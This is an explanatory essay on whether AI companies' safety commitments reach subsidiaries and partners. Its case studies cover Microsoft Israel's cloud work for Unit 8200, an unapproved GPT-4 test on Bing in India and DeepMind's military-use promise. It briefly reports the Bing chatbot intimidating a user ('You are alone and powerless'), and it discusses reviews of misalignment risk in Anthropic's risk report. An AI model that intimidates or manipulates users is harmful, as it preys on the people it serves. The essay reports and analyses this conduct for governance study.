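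They also scored each company on its flagship model, so a subsidiary that sold an adapted version without testing it would not have changed its parent's score. The method works for promises that a central laboratory keeps or breaks, but it could not have detected anything that happened in Warsaw.

Outside scoring gets harder when companies publish less. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The effects of models after deployment are among the largest gaps in disclosure.

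### What a reviewer with access can see

METR, the non-profit that surveyed frontier safety frameworks, has also read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scorer working from published documents has only the redacted public version.

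The reviewers still had limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Readers have to trust both parties on this, since a vetoed review would never have been published.

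METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, a capability level that a company sets below the point of real danger. A company can therefore be late in following its own rules even when its models are safe.

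Even good access has mostly been limited to headquarters. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, and much of its argument is about Anthropic's own monitoring and security. That focus makes sense for misalignment risk, but it leaves open how customers, resellers and partners configure the models.

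The same report shows that headquarters may not know the state of its own safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks. An executive who filled in a questionnaire during those months could have honestly reported that the safeguard was in place. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapse, and a scorecard that only counted admitted failures would lower its score for doing so.

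### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

In July 2026 the American radio programme Here & Now covered a third-party review of the leading AI companies. Its report, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), said the companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Weakening a commitment is different from breaking one, although either may leave the public with less protection.

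A company breaks a promise when it violates the text in force at the time. If it rewrites the promise first, the same action may comply. Suppose a framework requires two weeks of outside testing before any release. Releasing a model after three days of testing would break the promise, but if the company first shortened the requirement to three days, the release would comply and its record would show no violation.

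Outsiders can easily confuse a breach of a policy with a weakening of it. A scorer who checks conduct against the current text will miss the weakening, and one who uses an old copy may report a breach that never happened. To tell them apart, a scorer needs every version of the policy with its dates, and the date of each decision. The difference can also have legal consequences, as in the alleged breaches of California law.

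It is sometimes reasonable for a company to rewrite its safety policy. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a prescribed test may become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Listing the changes in one place lets outsiders compare the versions and argue about whether each change is an improvement, which some may not be.

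The timing of a change is probably the best clue to its purpose. If a company relaxes a rule the week before a launch that would have failed under the old version, it needs to explain why. This is less of a concern when the change comes months before any model approaches the rule's limit, since the company at least didn't have a particular launch in mind. It also helps to know whether the company announced the change and gave its reasons, and whether the new text requires less work or just different work.

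A corporate group's headquarters can also change a rule for every unit in one afternoon while the units go on using the old one. If the group tightens its testing requirement in March and the Warsaw office works from last year's copy until June, the office breaks the new rule even though it follows its copy correctly. Units can also rewrite a promise. When the condition about the nurse became a recommendation in the sales contract, the subsidiary complied with the contract but did not keep the group's promise, even though the published policy had not changed.

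### A survey that would answer the question

To measure how far commitments reach, researchers would have to survey headquarters and units of the same corporate groups, then check both sets of answers against records of what each unit deployed. Kostova and Roth surveyed a matched sample of managers and employees at one multinational, so the survey part is feasible, but checking the answers against deployment records would be new.

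The researchers would first list each group's units from company registers and internal charts, because headquarters might suggest only its best ones. They would then ask headquarters and each unit, "Of the AI systems released to customers in the past twelve months, what share completed the group's review before release?" Headquarters would answer for the whole group and each unit for itself. Engineers and sales staff would say anonymously what the group's rule required for the last system they had worked on, who approved its final settings and whether anything changed afterwards. Asking about one system helps because people remember a particular case better than a general tendency, and the Australian results suggest that they also judge it less generously.

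The list of deployments should come from contracts, invoices and cloud accounts, because customers will almost certainly have received a bill even for systems that skipped review. The researchers would draw a random sample from that list and look up, for each system, the policy version in force, the review date, any conditions the reviewers had set and the settings the customer received.

The sample need not be huge. If 27 out of 100 randomly chosen deployments had gone through review, the true share for that group would probably lie between about 18% and 36%. With 400 deployments, the range would narrow to roughly 23% to 31%. Deployments from the same unit tend to be similar, so the researchers would have to spread the sample over many units. They should also include extra cases from small foreign subsidiaries and from high-risk uses such as healthcare, and could weight the results to correct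 for the oversampling.

With these data they could estimate each link in the invented example separately. If headquarters reported 90%, the units reported 60% and the records showed 27%, the group would know that its units were overstating their compliance and that headquarters was overstating it further. If all three figures were 27%, headquarters and the units would already know about the problem, and better reporting would not fix it.

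Companies that volunteered for such a study would probably be those with the least to hide, so the first results would look too good. A regulator or an auditor with a right to see the records could avoid that bias. Even then, the researchers would need to draw the sample themselves, because a corporate group that chose its own hundred deployments could get almost any percentage it wanted.

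## What happened between Microsoft and its Israeli subsidiary?

No researcher has yet checked a headquarters' account of its deployments against its subsidiaries' accounts and the records. Outsiders can partly do this for Microsoft's relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense, because journalists, a law firm and Microsoft's own managers all investigated it in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft Israel, the group's local sales and marketing office, handled the ministry's account. In May 2025 headquarters announced that it had found no breach of its terms of use, and four months later it cut off the ministry's access to some services. Microsoft has confirmed this, but most of what outsiders know about the subsidiary's part comes from unnamed sources.

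### What the terms barred

The ministry used Azure, the cloud through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI services. Microsoft's general Acceptable Use Policy covers all of these. As worded in August 2026, it bars customers from using a service unlawfully or "to violate the rights of others", but does not mention surveillance. Microsoft has a separate code of conduct for AI services, and the April 2025 version forbids unlawful surveillance, as well as ongoing surveillance of a person through their personal data without valid consent.

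If a customer who only stored recordings broke any clause, it would therefore have been the general one. Microsoft's leaders read that clause broadly. In August 2025, the company announced that its standard terms prohibited storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in an email to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. Even if it had, a sales manager in Israel who searched for "mass surveillance" in a policy worded like the 2026 one would not have found the phrase.

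### From "no evidence" to a cut-off

Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. Microsoft employees protested, and in mid-May headquarters published the results of an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

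Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that the company did not name the outside firm or release the firm's report. Microsoft also did not answer when they asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, along with leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July the Israeli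 military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. The military's spokesperson later went further, saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's subsequent findings are hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement.

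On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled a set of services for a unit within the ministry. The investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the customer's files.

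Some news reports went further than Microsoft's public statements. SecurityWeek, for example, reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. The cut-off suggests that Microsoft may have believed this, but the company has confirmed only that it found supporting evidence and disabled services.

By then much of the data may already have left Europe. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator and attached internal Microsoft screenshots from whistleblowers. In the complaint, reported in the Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group alleges that Microsoft sharply raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once, that a bulk transfer to Israel began the day after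 The Guardian's report, and that Microsoft opened its inquiry only after making the transfer possible. Microsoft answered that moving the data was the customer's choice and "in no way impeded our investigation". The regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

If the campaigners are right, someone at Microsoft made an important deployment decision by changing a storage limit, as the engineers in the hypothetical Warsaw case did by changing a score. The complaint also involves another subsidiary, Microsoft Ireland, which the campaigners say was responsible for the processing under European law. The Israeli office sold the service, and the servers were in the Netherlands.

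Microsoft told The Irish Times that its inquiry led the customer to store the data with another provider. The company enforced its own rule and lost some business, but the archive probably survived, so the cut-off may have changed very little for the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded.

### How much of this is about AI?

Most of what the reporters described was storage, which Microsoft could have sold without any AI. But Unit 8200 reportedly aimed to store "a million calls an hour", far more than people could listen to. Software that transcribes and translates speech makes such an archive far more useful, and Microsoft confirms that it sold the ministry AI services, including translation. It has not disclosed which AI services it disabled or what the unit did with them.

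The case is therefore a better test of an acceptable-use policy than of other AI commitments. A frontier safety framework would not have helped, since nobody claimed that a model was dangerously capable. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the reviewers who handle its "Sensitive Uses" of AI ever examined the project. The case is still relevant to other commitments because information about an AI system sold to the same ministry would have to pass through the same sales office, under the same privacy rules, and probably through some of the same employees with security clearances.

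### The departures in Israel

In early May 2026, Microsoft Israel announced that Alon Haimovich, its country general manager, would leave after four years. Microsoft gave no public reason and declined to comment on the press reports that followed.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Haimovich left after an investigation by global management. A team from abroad had arrived several weeks earlier to examine the sales department that dealt with the ministry, and had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left. If the report is accurate, headquarters may have lost confidence in both the people who sold the service and those who were supposed to enforce its rules locally.

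Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, published the same day, gave mostly the same account. It reported that the team had looked especially at the reliability of the branch's reports to global management, and that headquarters apparently feared other bodies were breaking Microsoft's terms while the local office ignored it.

Globes reported that the subsidiary had answered to regional managers in Dubai and would now come under Microsoft France until a new manager arrived. Ynet wrote that company sources denied this. In August, Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, previously the head of Nvidia's Israeli business. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) repeated that Haimovich had left because of the investigation, but added that he "was temporarily switched to managing Microsoft's French branch". This differs from Globes' earlier report and is probably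 a garbled version of it. Microsoft has not confirmed either version, so the French arrangement remains doubtful.

### The June 2026 summary

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 by publishing a summary of a few pages, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not say how the ministry answered. The summary also omits the departures in Israel, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) pointed out.

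The summary commits Microsoft to five follow-up steps:

- Microsoft is changing the review that national security contracts go through before anyone signs them. Such a review already existed, but Microsoft does not disclose whether the work for Unit 8200 passed through it.
- It is re-examining how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review its use policies and how it applies them, for instance when a project grows or events overtake it. Its human rights team is reconsidering what should trigger extra checks.
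- It will give employees more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and when to pass a question upwards.
- It has added a reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can raise concerns about the development or deployment of technology, anonymously if they wish.

The reporting channel has existed since autumn 2025. Microsoft describes the contract review as "well underway" and promises to cover the new channel in its next annual training, but sets no deadline for finishing the rest.

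The periodic reviews could matter most. Unit 8200's leaders reportedly hoped to increase their stored data tenfold within a few years, so a reviewer who approved the project at the start would have approved something much smaller. Still, Microsoft does not promise any check on a subsidiary's account that works without the subsidiary's help, such as an alert at headquarters when an intelligence agency's storage suddenly grows.

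### Did the subsidiary keep headquarters in the dark?

The press reports from Israel mostly suggest that the subsidiary withheld information. The Guardian had raised this possibility in a follow-up within days of its first report. According to Arab News's account of that follow-up, the May 2025 finding was understood to rest on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, which senior executives had begun to doubt. The executives were also asking whether some employees had felt more loyal to their country than to the company, which would be an extreme case of institutional duality.

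The Guardian had identified several Israel-based employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 and had served in it or were reservists. That is weak evidence of disloyalty, because most Jewish Israelis have to do military service and many people in the country's technology industry come from this unit. An intelligence source's account of what the subsidiary's executives heard is better evidence. The source told +972 Magazine that officially nobody was supposed to tell them what the data were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," because the unit had explained that it was running out of space for audio files.

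Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* adds that documents cited in earlier reports suggested Haimovich had helped expand the relationship with the unit. But expanding business with a customer is a country manager's job, and none of these reports includes Haimovich's account. This version of events also benefits headquarters by blaming the Israeli subsidiary, so the departures show at most whom headquarters held responsible.

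Withheld information also can't explain everything, because Covington found its evidence in Microsoft's own business records, and someone in the corporate group was billing the ministry for storage in the Netherlands all along.

### Could headquarters have looked?

Microsoft's explanation is customer privacy. The company does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation, and Smith thanked The Guardian for using sources who had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is a serious reason, because a cloud company that read its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation would soon lose most of its hospital and law firm customers.

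Security clearances may also have stopped information from reaching Microsoft. An employee with a clearance from a foreign government can be legally forbidden to tell the employer what the work involves. Microsoft does not claim that this happened in Israel, but it chose clearances as one of its five areas for reform. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use*, report that the changes concern clearances issued by foreign governments. The reason staff kept quiet matters because dismissals might deter silence meant to protect a sale, but a legal duty of secrecy would bind their successors too.

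Privacy explains why headquarters could not be sure what the recordings contained, but not why headquarters failed to become suspicious. The Covington review reached its conclusions without opening any files. Invoices, emails and storage figures were enough to justify a cut-off in September, and many of them must have existed in May.

Headquarters also has better tools for detecting violations in AI services than in storage. Microsoft's current terms allow it to run automated classifiers to detect violations in customers' use of AI. But the code of conduct refers to customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified abuse monitoring, and the public does not know whether the ministry was one of them.

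### What did headquarters already know?

The most damaging possibility is that headquarters knew enough to object and chose not to. According to +972 Magazine, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in late 2021 and won support for a separate area within Azure. Leaked documents reportedly record that Nadella called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. They also reportedly record that the unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data, including secret and top secret material, to Azure. By 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

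Microsoft told the reporters that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that the purpose was to strengthen cybersecurity, and that any allegation of leadership involvement in the surveillance project was false. The leaked documents do not clearly contradict that denial. As +972 Magazine describes them, they don't appear to state the project's ultimate goal, and the summaries of the meeting never mention Palestinians.

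An executive could therefore have read these papers without learning that the data included millions of civilians' calls. But a signals intelligence agency's job is to intercept communications, so when one says it will move most of its data to a company's servers, the company has every reason to ask whose communications they are. Israel's Justice Ministry had itself warned in 2022 that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

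Headquarters also had later chances to ask. After the October 2023 attack, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help in finding hostages, and it considered each request individually, granting some and refusing others. So Microsoft could supervise this customer closely when it wanted to. The Associated Press had also reported the link between Azure and mass surveillance about three months before the May statement.

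The public record supports the criticism that Microsoft's leaders had good reason to ask what Unit 8200 would store and either did not ask or accepted a convenient answer. It does not show that they knowingly approved the surveillance of civilians. The criticism is consistent with the subsidiary having withheld some information, since a local manager who knows that headquarters wants a contract has little reason to volunteer bad news. It is also consistent with the secrecy that comes with security clearances, which gives both sides a respectable reason not to discuss the matter.

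### Why reporters found what the first review missed

The reporters had better sources than Microsoft's first reviewers. The reviewers interviewed the company's employees and, if The Guardian's account is right, relied on assurances from the people whose conduct was in question. The reporters also spoke to Israeli intelligence officers, who knew what was in the files because they had put it there or used it. Microsoft could not have ordered those officers to talk. Sources inside Microsoft also took less risk in talking anonymously to a newspaper than in answering a company lawyer by name, as long as nobody identified them.

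The reviewers and the reporters were also looking for different things. In May Microsoft was mainly answering the accusation that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. That is very hard to establish from business records, because a storage invoice doesn't show which building an air force bombed. The Guardian's report named a unit, a type of data and the country where the servers were. Covington could therefore check whether the ministry's account included storage in the Netherlands, and found that it did. Microsoft partly acknowledged the difference in August, when it called the new allegations "additional and precise".

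Less trusting reviewers might still have found the storage in May. The Associated Press had already given them a lead, and they could have started by asking local staff to explain each of the ministry's largest and fastest-growing accounts. Microsoft has never published the reviewers' report, so nobody outside the company knows whether they tried this.

Trusted Technology Review may bring such information to headquarters sooner if employees trust it. But only Microsoft's employees can use it, so it would not have been available to the intelligence officers who gave the reporters much of their story, or to the Palestinians in the recordings. An employee with a foreign security clearance may also break the law by using it.

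In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gave Microsoft credit for acting at all but complained that outsiders had to infer the link between Haimovich's departure and the investigation. Staff at other Microsoft subsidiaries have to infer it too, unless headquarters has told them privately. A sales manager in another country who reads only the June summary would learn that training will improve but would find nothing about anyone losing a job.

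Some shareholders want Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks work. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) notes that a majority rejected a proposal for such a report in December 2025. The proposal won more than 26% support, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and is due for another vote on 8 December 2026. Its backers now hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the year before. The report would be most useful if it included the dated correspondence between Herzliya and headquarters about Unit 8200, so that readers could see what headquarters asked and what the subsidiary answered.

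## What happens when the promise and the launch sit in different places?

In the Israeli case, Microsoft's headquarters made the promise and a foreign office looked after the customer. The same separation can occur without a foreign sales office. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to review new models together, but Microsoft ran the search engine that used them. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise about military use from Google, whose cloud business later signed the military contracts. Meta gave its staff a rulebook that permitted chatbot behavior that conflicted with what it told the public. The cases differ in who made the promise, who could launch, who could stop the launch and who heard about it in time.

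### The safety board and the test in India

The joint board Microsoft described to the British government in 2023 is the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Teams prepared files for the board on how they had found, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests where appropriate. Microsoft wrote that several frontier models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

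"Downstream deployment" presumably means putting a model into another product, such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If so, the remit covers a trial on real Bing users, unless the companies had an exception for small experiments. But Microsoft wrote this description in 2023, and the trial was in 2022, under rules that are not public.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division until that April, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 (the NZ Herald reprinted the article). Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more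 widely. In his experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

Fortune (2023) reproduced an exchange in which the chatbot told Gupta, a user in India, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied that doing so would be futile. This happened months before the chatbot, code-named Sydney, became notorious in the United States for similar behaviour. After one of those later incidents, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair argument for testing a chatbot on a limited public first, provided that somebody reads the feedback. Semafor reported in 2023 that early testers had complained about Sydney. These reports don't show which model wrote the messages to Gupta.

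### Microsoft's changing account

In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Later that year Microsoft told the British government that it had released Bing's chatbot gradually, after many rounds of expert testing and then a limited preview, but this account of the launch did not mention India.

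When Kokotajlo made his allegation, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it. Shaw said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, but Microsoft may have corrected itself sooner.

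The denial could have been an honest mistake. Search engine companies constantly test variations on small groups of users, and Shaw may have asked someone who knew only about the older models. But in that case Microsoft's head office could not reliably say in 2024 which model its search engine had shown to people two years earlier. Shaw's remark about a predecessor doesn't help Microsoft much either, because the joint procedures dated from 2021 by the company's own account, so the Bing team already had some body it could have asked in 2022.

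### Who at OpenAI knew?

The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, was mainly about whether people could trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and covered India only briefly. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos by senior colleagues who had come to doubt him. In the passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

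The safety board was supposed to approve the test, and OpenAI's board of directors was supposed to oversee OpenAI, which had helped create the safety board. If both accounts are right, the safety board learned of the test from complaints, and at least one director learned of it from a chance conversation.

The accounts differ on the model involved. The New Yorker passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT, while Kokotajlo and Madhyamam refer to GPT-4. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, though the advice may instead have concerned the later, wider launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft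 about the risks of a Bing chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4.

Microsoft has confirmed that the test happened. The claim that it went ahead without approval still rests on accounts from former OpenAI employees and on The New Yorker's reporting, and no minutes from the safety board are public.

### What the Musk trial left undecided

McCauley gave evidence in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Musk accused them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders, and accused Microsoft of helping. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

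On the same day the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI preparing for the risks of artificial general intelligence. She said the company was becoming less interested in research and more in products. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue this work, and she left.

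In Piedmont Exedra's account, neither McCauley nor Campbell discussed India. McCauley's evidence is still relevant, because OpenAI's directors could learn what a partner was doing with an unreleased model only from Altman. Campbell's evidence concerns which safety work OpenAI continued to fund and has little to do with who could stop a launch.

The trial did include a dispute about a skipped safety review, but it concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance paid by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed that Molo's facts were correct, because judging them was not his role as an expert witness.

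Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave evidence that was closer to first-hand. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her broader complaint that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

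The two episodes are separate, although both names include GPT-4. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, OpenAI was releasing its own model, and Musk's side blamed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In India, Microsoft ran the launch, and the complaint is that it did not wait for its partner's agreement. The testimony about GPT-4 Turbo does not show that Altman approved the Indian test.

Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI director, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, long after the test in India.

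On 18 May the jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation, finding that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury decided the case on time limits, the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI and Microsoft followed their review procedures.

One exchange at the trial helps explain the Indian test. Microsoft's lawyer asked Altman what rights Microsoft would have to artificial general intelligence if OpenAI chose not to sell it. Altman answered that if OpenAI held some research back for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." A company can stop a partner's launch by refusing to supply the model, but only before the partner has it. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and by 2022 Microsoft evidently had an early GPT-4 that it could connect to Bing. From then on, OpenAI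 had to rely on the Bing team to ask for approval.

### DeepMind's promise and Google Cloud's customers

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to a 2024 account in TIME. DeepMind was the part of Google that cared most about this restriction, but it had no control over sales. Google did not publish the promise as a policy, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

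The promise lost its support over the following years. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the use of their work, but the board met only once. Google then replaced it with the AI Principles, a company-wide policy. The Principles ruled out weapons and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. But they allowed Google to build things that might cause harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and they did not forbid military customers. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more independence. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its other AI research team, Google Brain.

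Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, then built DeepMind's technology into the products it sold to governments and militaries. One customer was Israel's Ministry of Defense, under a wider contract with the Israeli government called Project Nimbus. De Laat counted DeepMind separately from Google in 2021 because the laboratory had its own principles, but by 2024 those principles gave it very little say over sales of its technology.

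On 16 May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter of protest. They said that any involvement with militaries and weapons makers went against the laboratory's mission and Google's AI Principles. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology
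- create a body that would keep military customers from using it in future

DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME saw, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. By August, Google had taken none of the three steps, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME.

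Ibrahim's answer may well have been accurate, but it covered what DeepMind itself would design and deploy, while the 2014 promise, as TIME reports it, covered how anyone would use the technology. If DeepMind trains a general model and Google Cloud sells it to a defence ministry, the sale breaks the 2014 promise but is consistent with Ibrahim's answer. Widder and Nafus heard similar reasoning from engineers who thought responsibility lay with the next person in the supply chain, though at DeepMind that person works for the same company.

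Ibrahim otherwise relied on the customers' contract. Google's acceptable-use policy forbids customers to use its products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into what government customers do on its infrastructure, so it might not be able to tell whether one was breaking the policy. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in the Israeli case.

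Google told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles. It said that Nimbus was for Israeli ministries that had accepted its terms and ran their work on its ordinary commercial cloud, and that the contract was not directed at secret, very sensitive or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. One of the signatories found this "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". The complaint seems fair, because describing what the contract is directed at doesn't rule out a ministry using a general-purpose service for something else. Ynetnews (2026) puts the contract at $1.2 billion and reports that it has drawn protests and that Google says it follows ethical standards.

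### From a rewritten pledge to a Pentagon contract

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and still led it, was one of the people on whose behalf Google had made the 2014 promise. He defended the new approach in a blog post written with another Google executive, James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

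In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that critics saw few enforceable limits on autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal.

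This contract does not appear to break the published Principles, because Google had changed them more than a year earlier. That gap makes it unlikely that Google removed the pledge for this one contract. But Google removed it only nine months after DeepMind's staff had cited that part of the Principles to oppose military sales.

OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, according to Nolan. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the label and that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing. Google's executives could have refused, as Anthropic did, but they had some reason to expect that refusing would be expensive.

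DeepMind's employees have tried to gain some power over these decisions through a union. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 staff connected to the London office. The employees want Google to restore the deleted pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each person the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google DeepMind replied that it had received a letter at an early stage of a standard process, that there had been no vote to unionise among its employees generally, and that it valued "constructive dialogue".

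The employees' campaign has a precedent in 2018, when thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a military contract, and several resigned. Google then dropped the contract and published the pledge. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position. The campaign now includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on Gemini. These could put pressure on Google because its cloud business depends on the models. An individual right to refuse would protect employees' consciences but probably wouldn't delay a contract, unless many refused at once or the work needed someone who couldn't be replaced.

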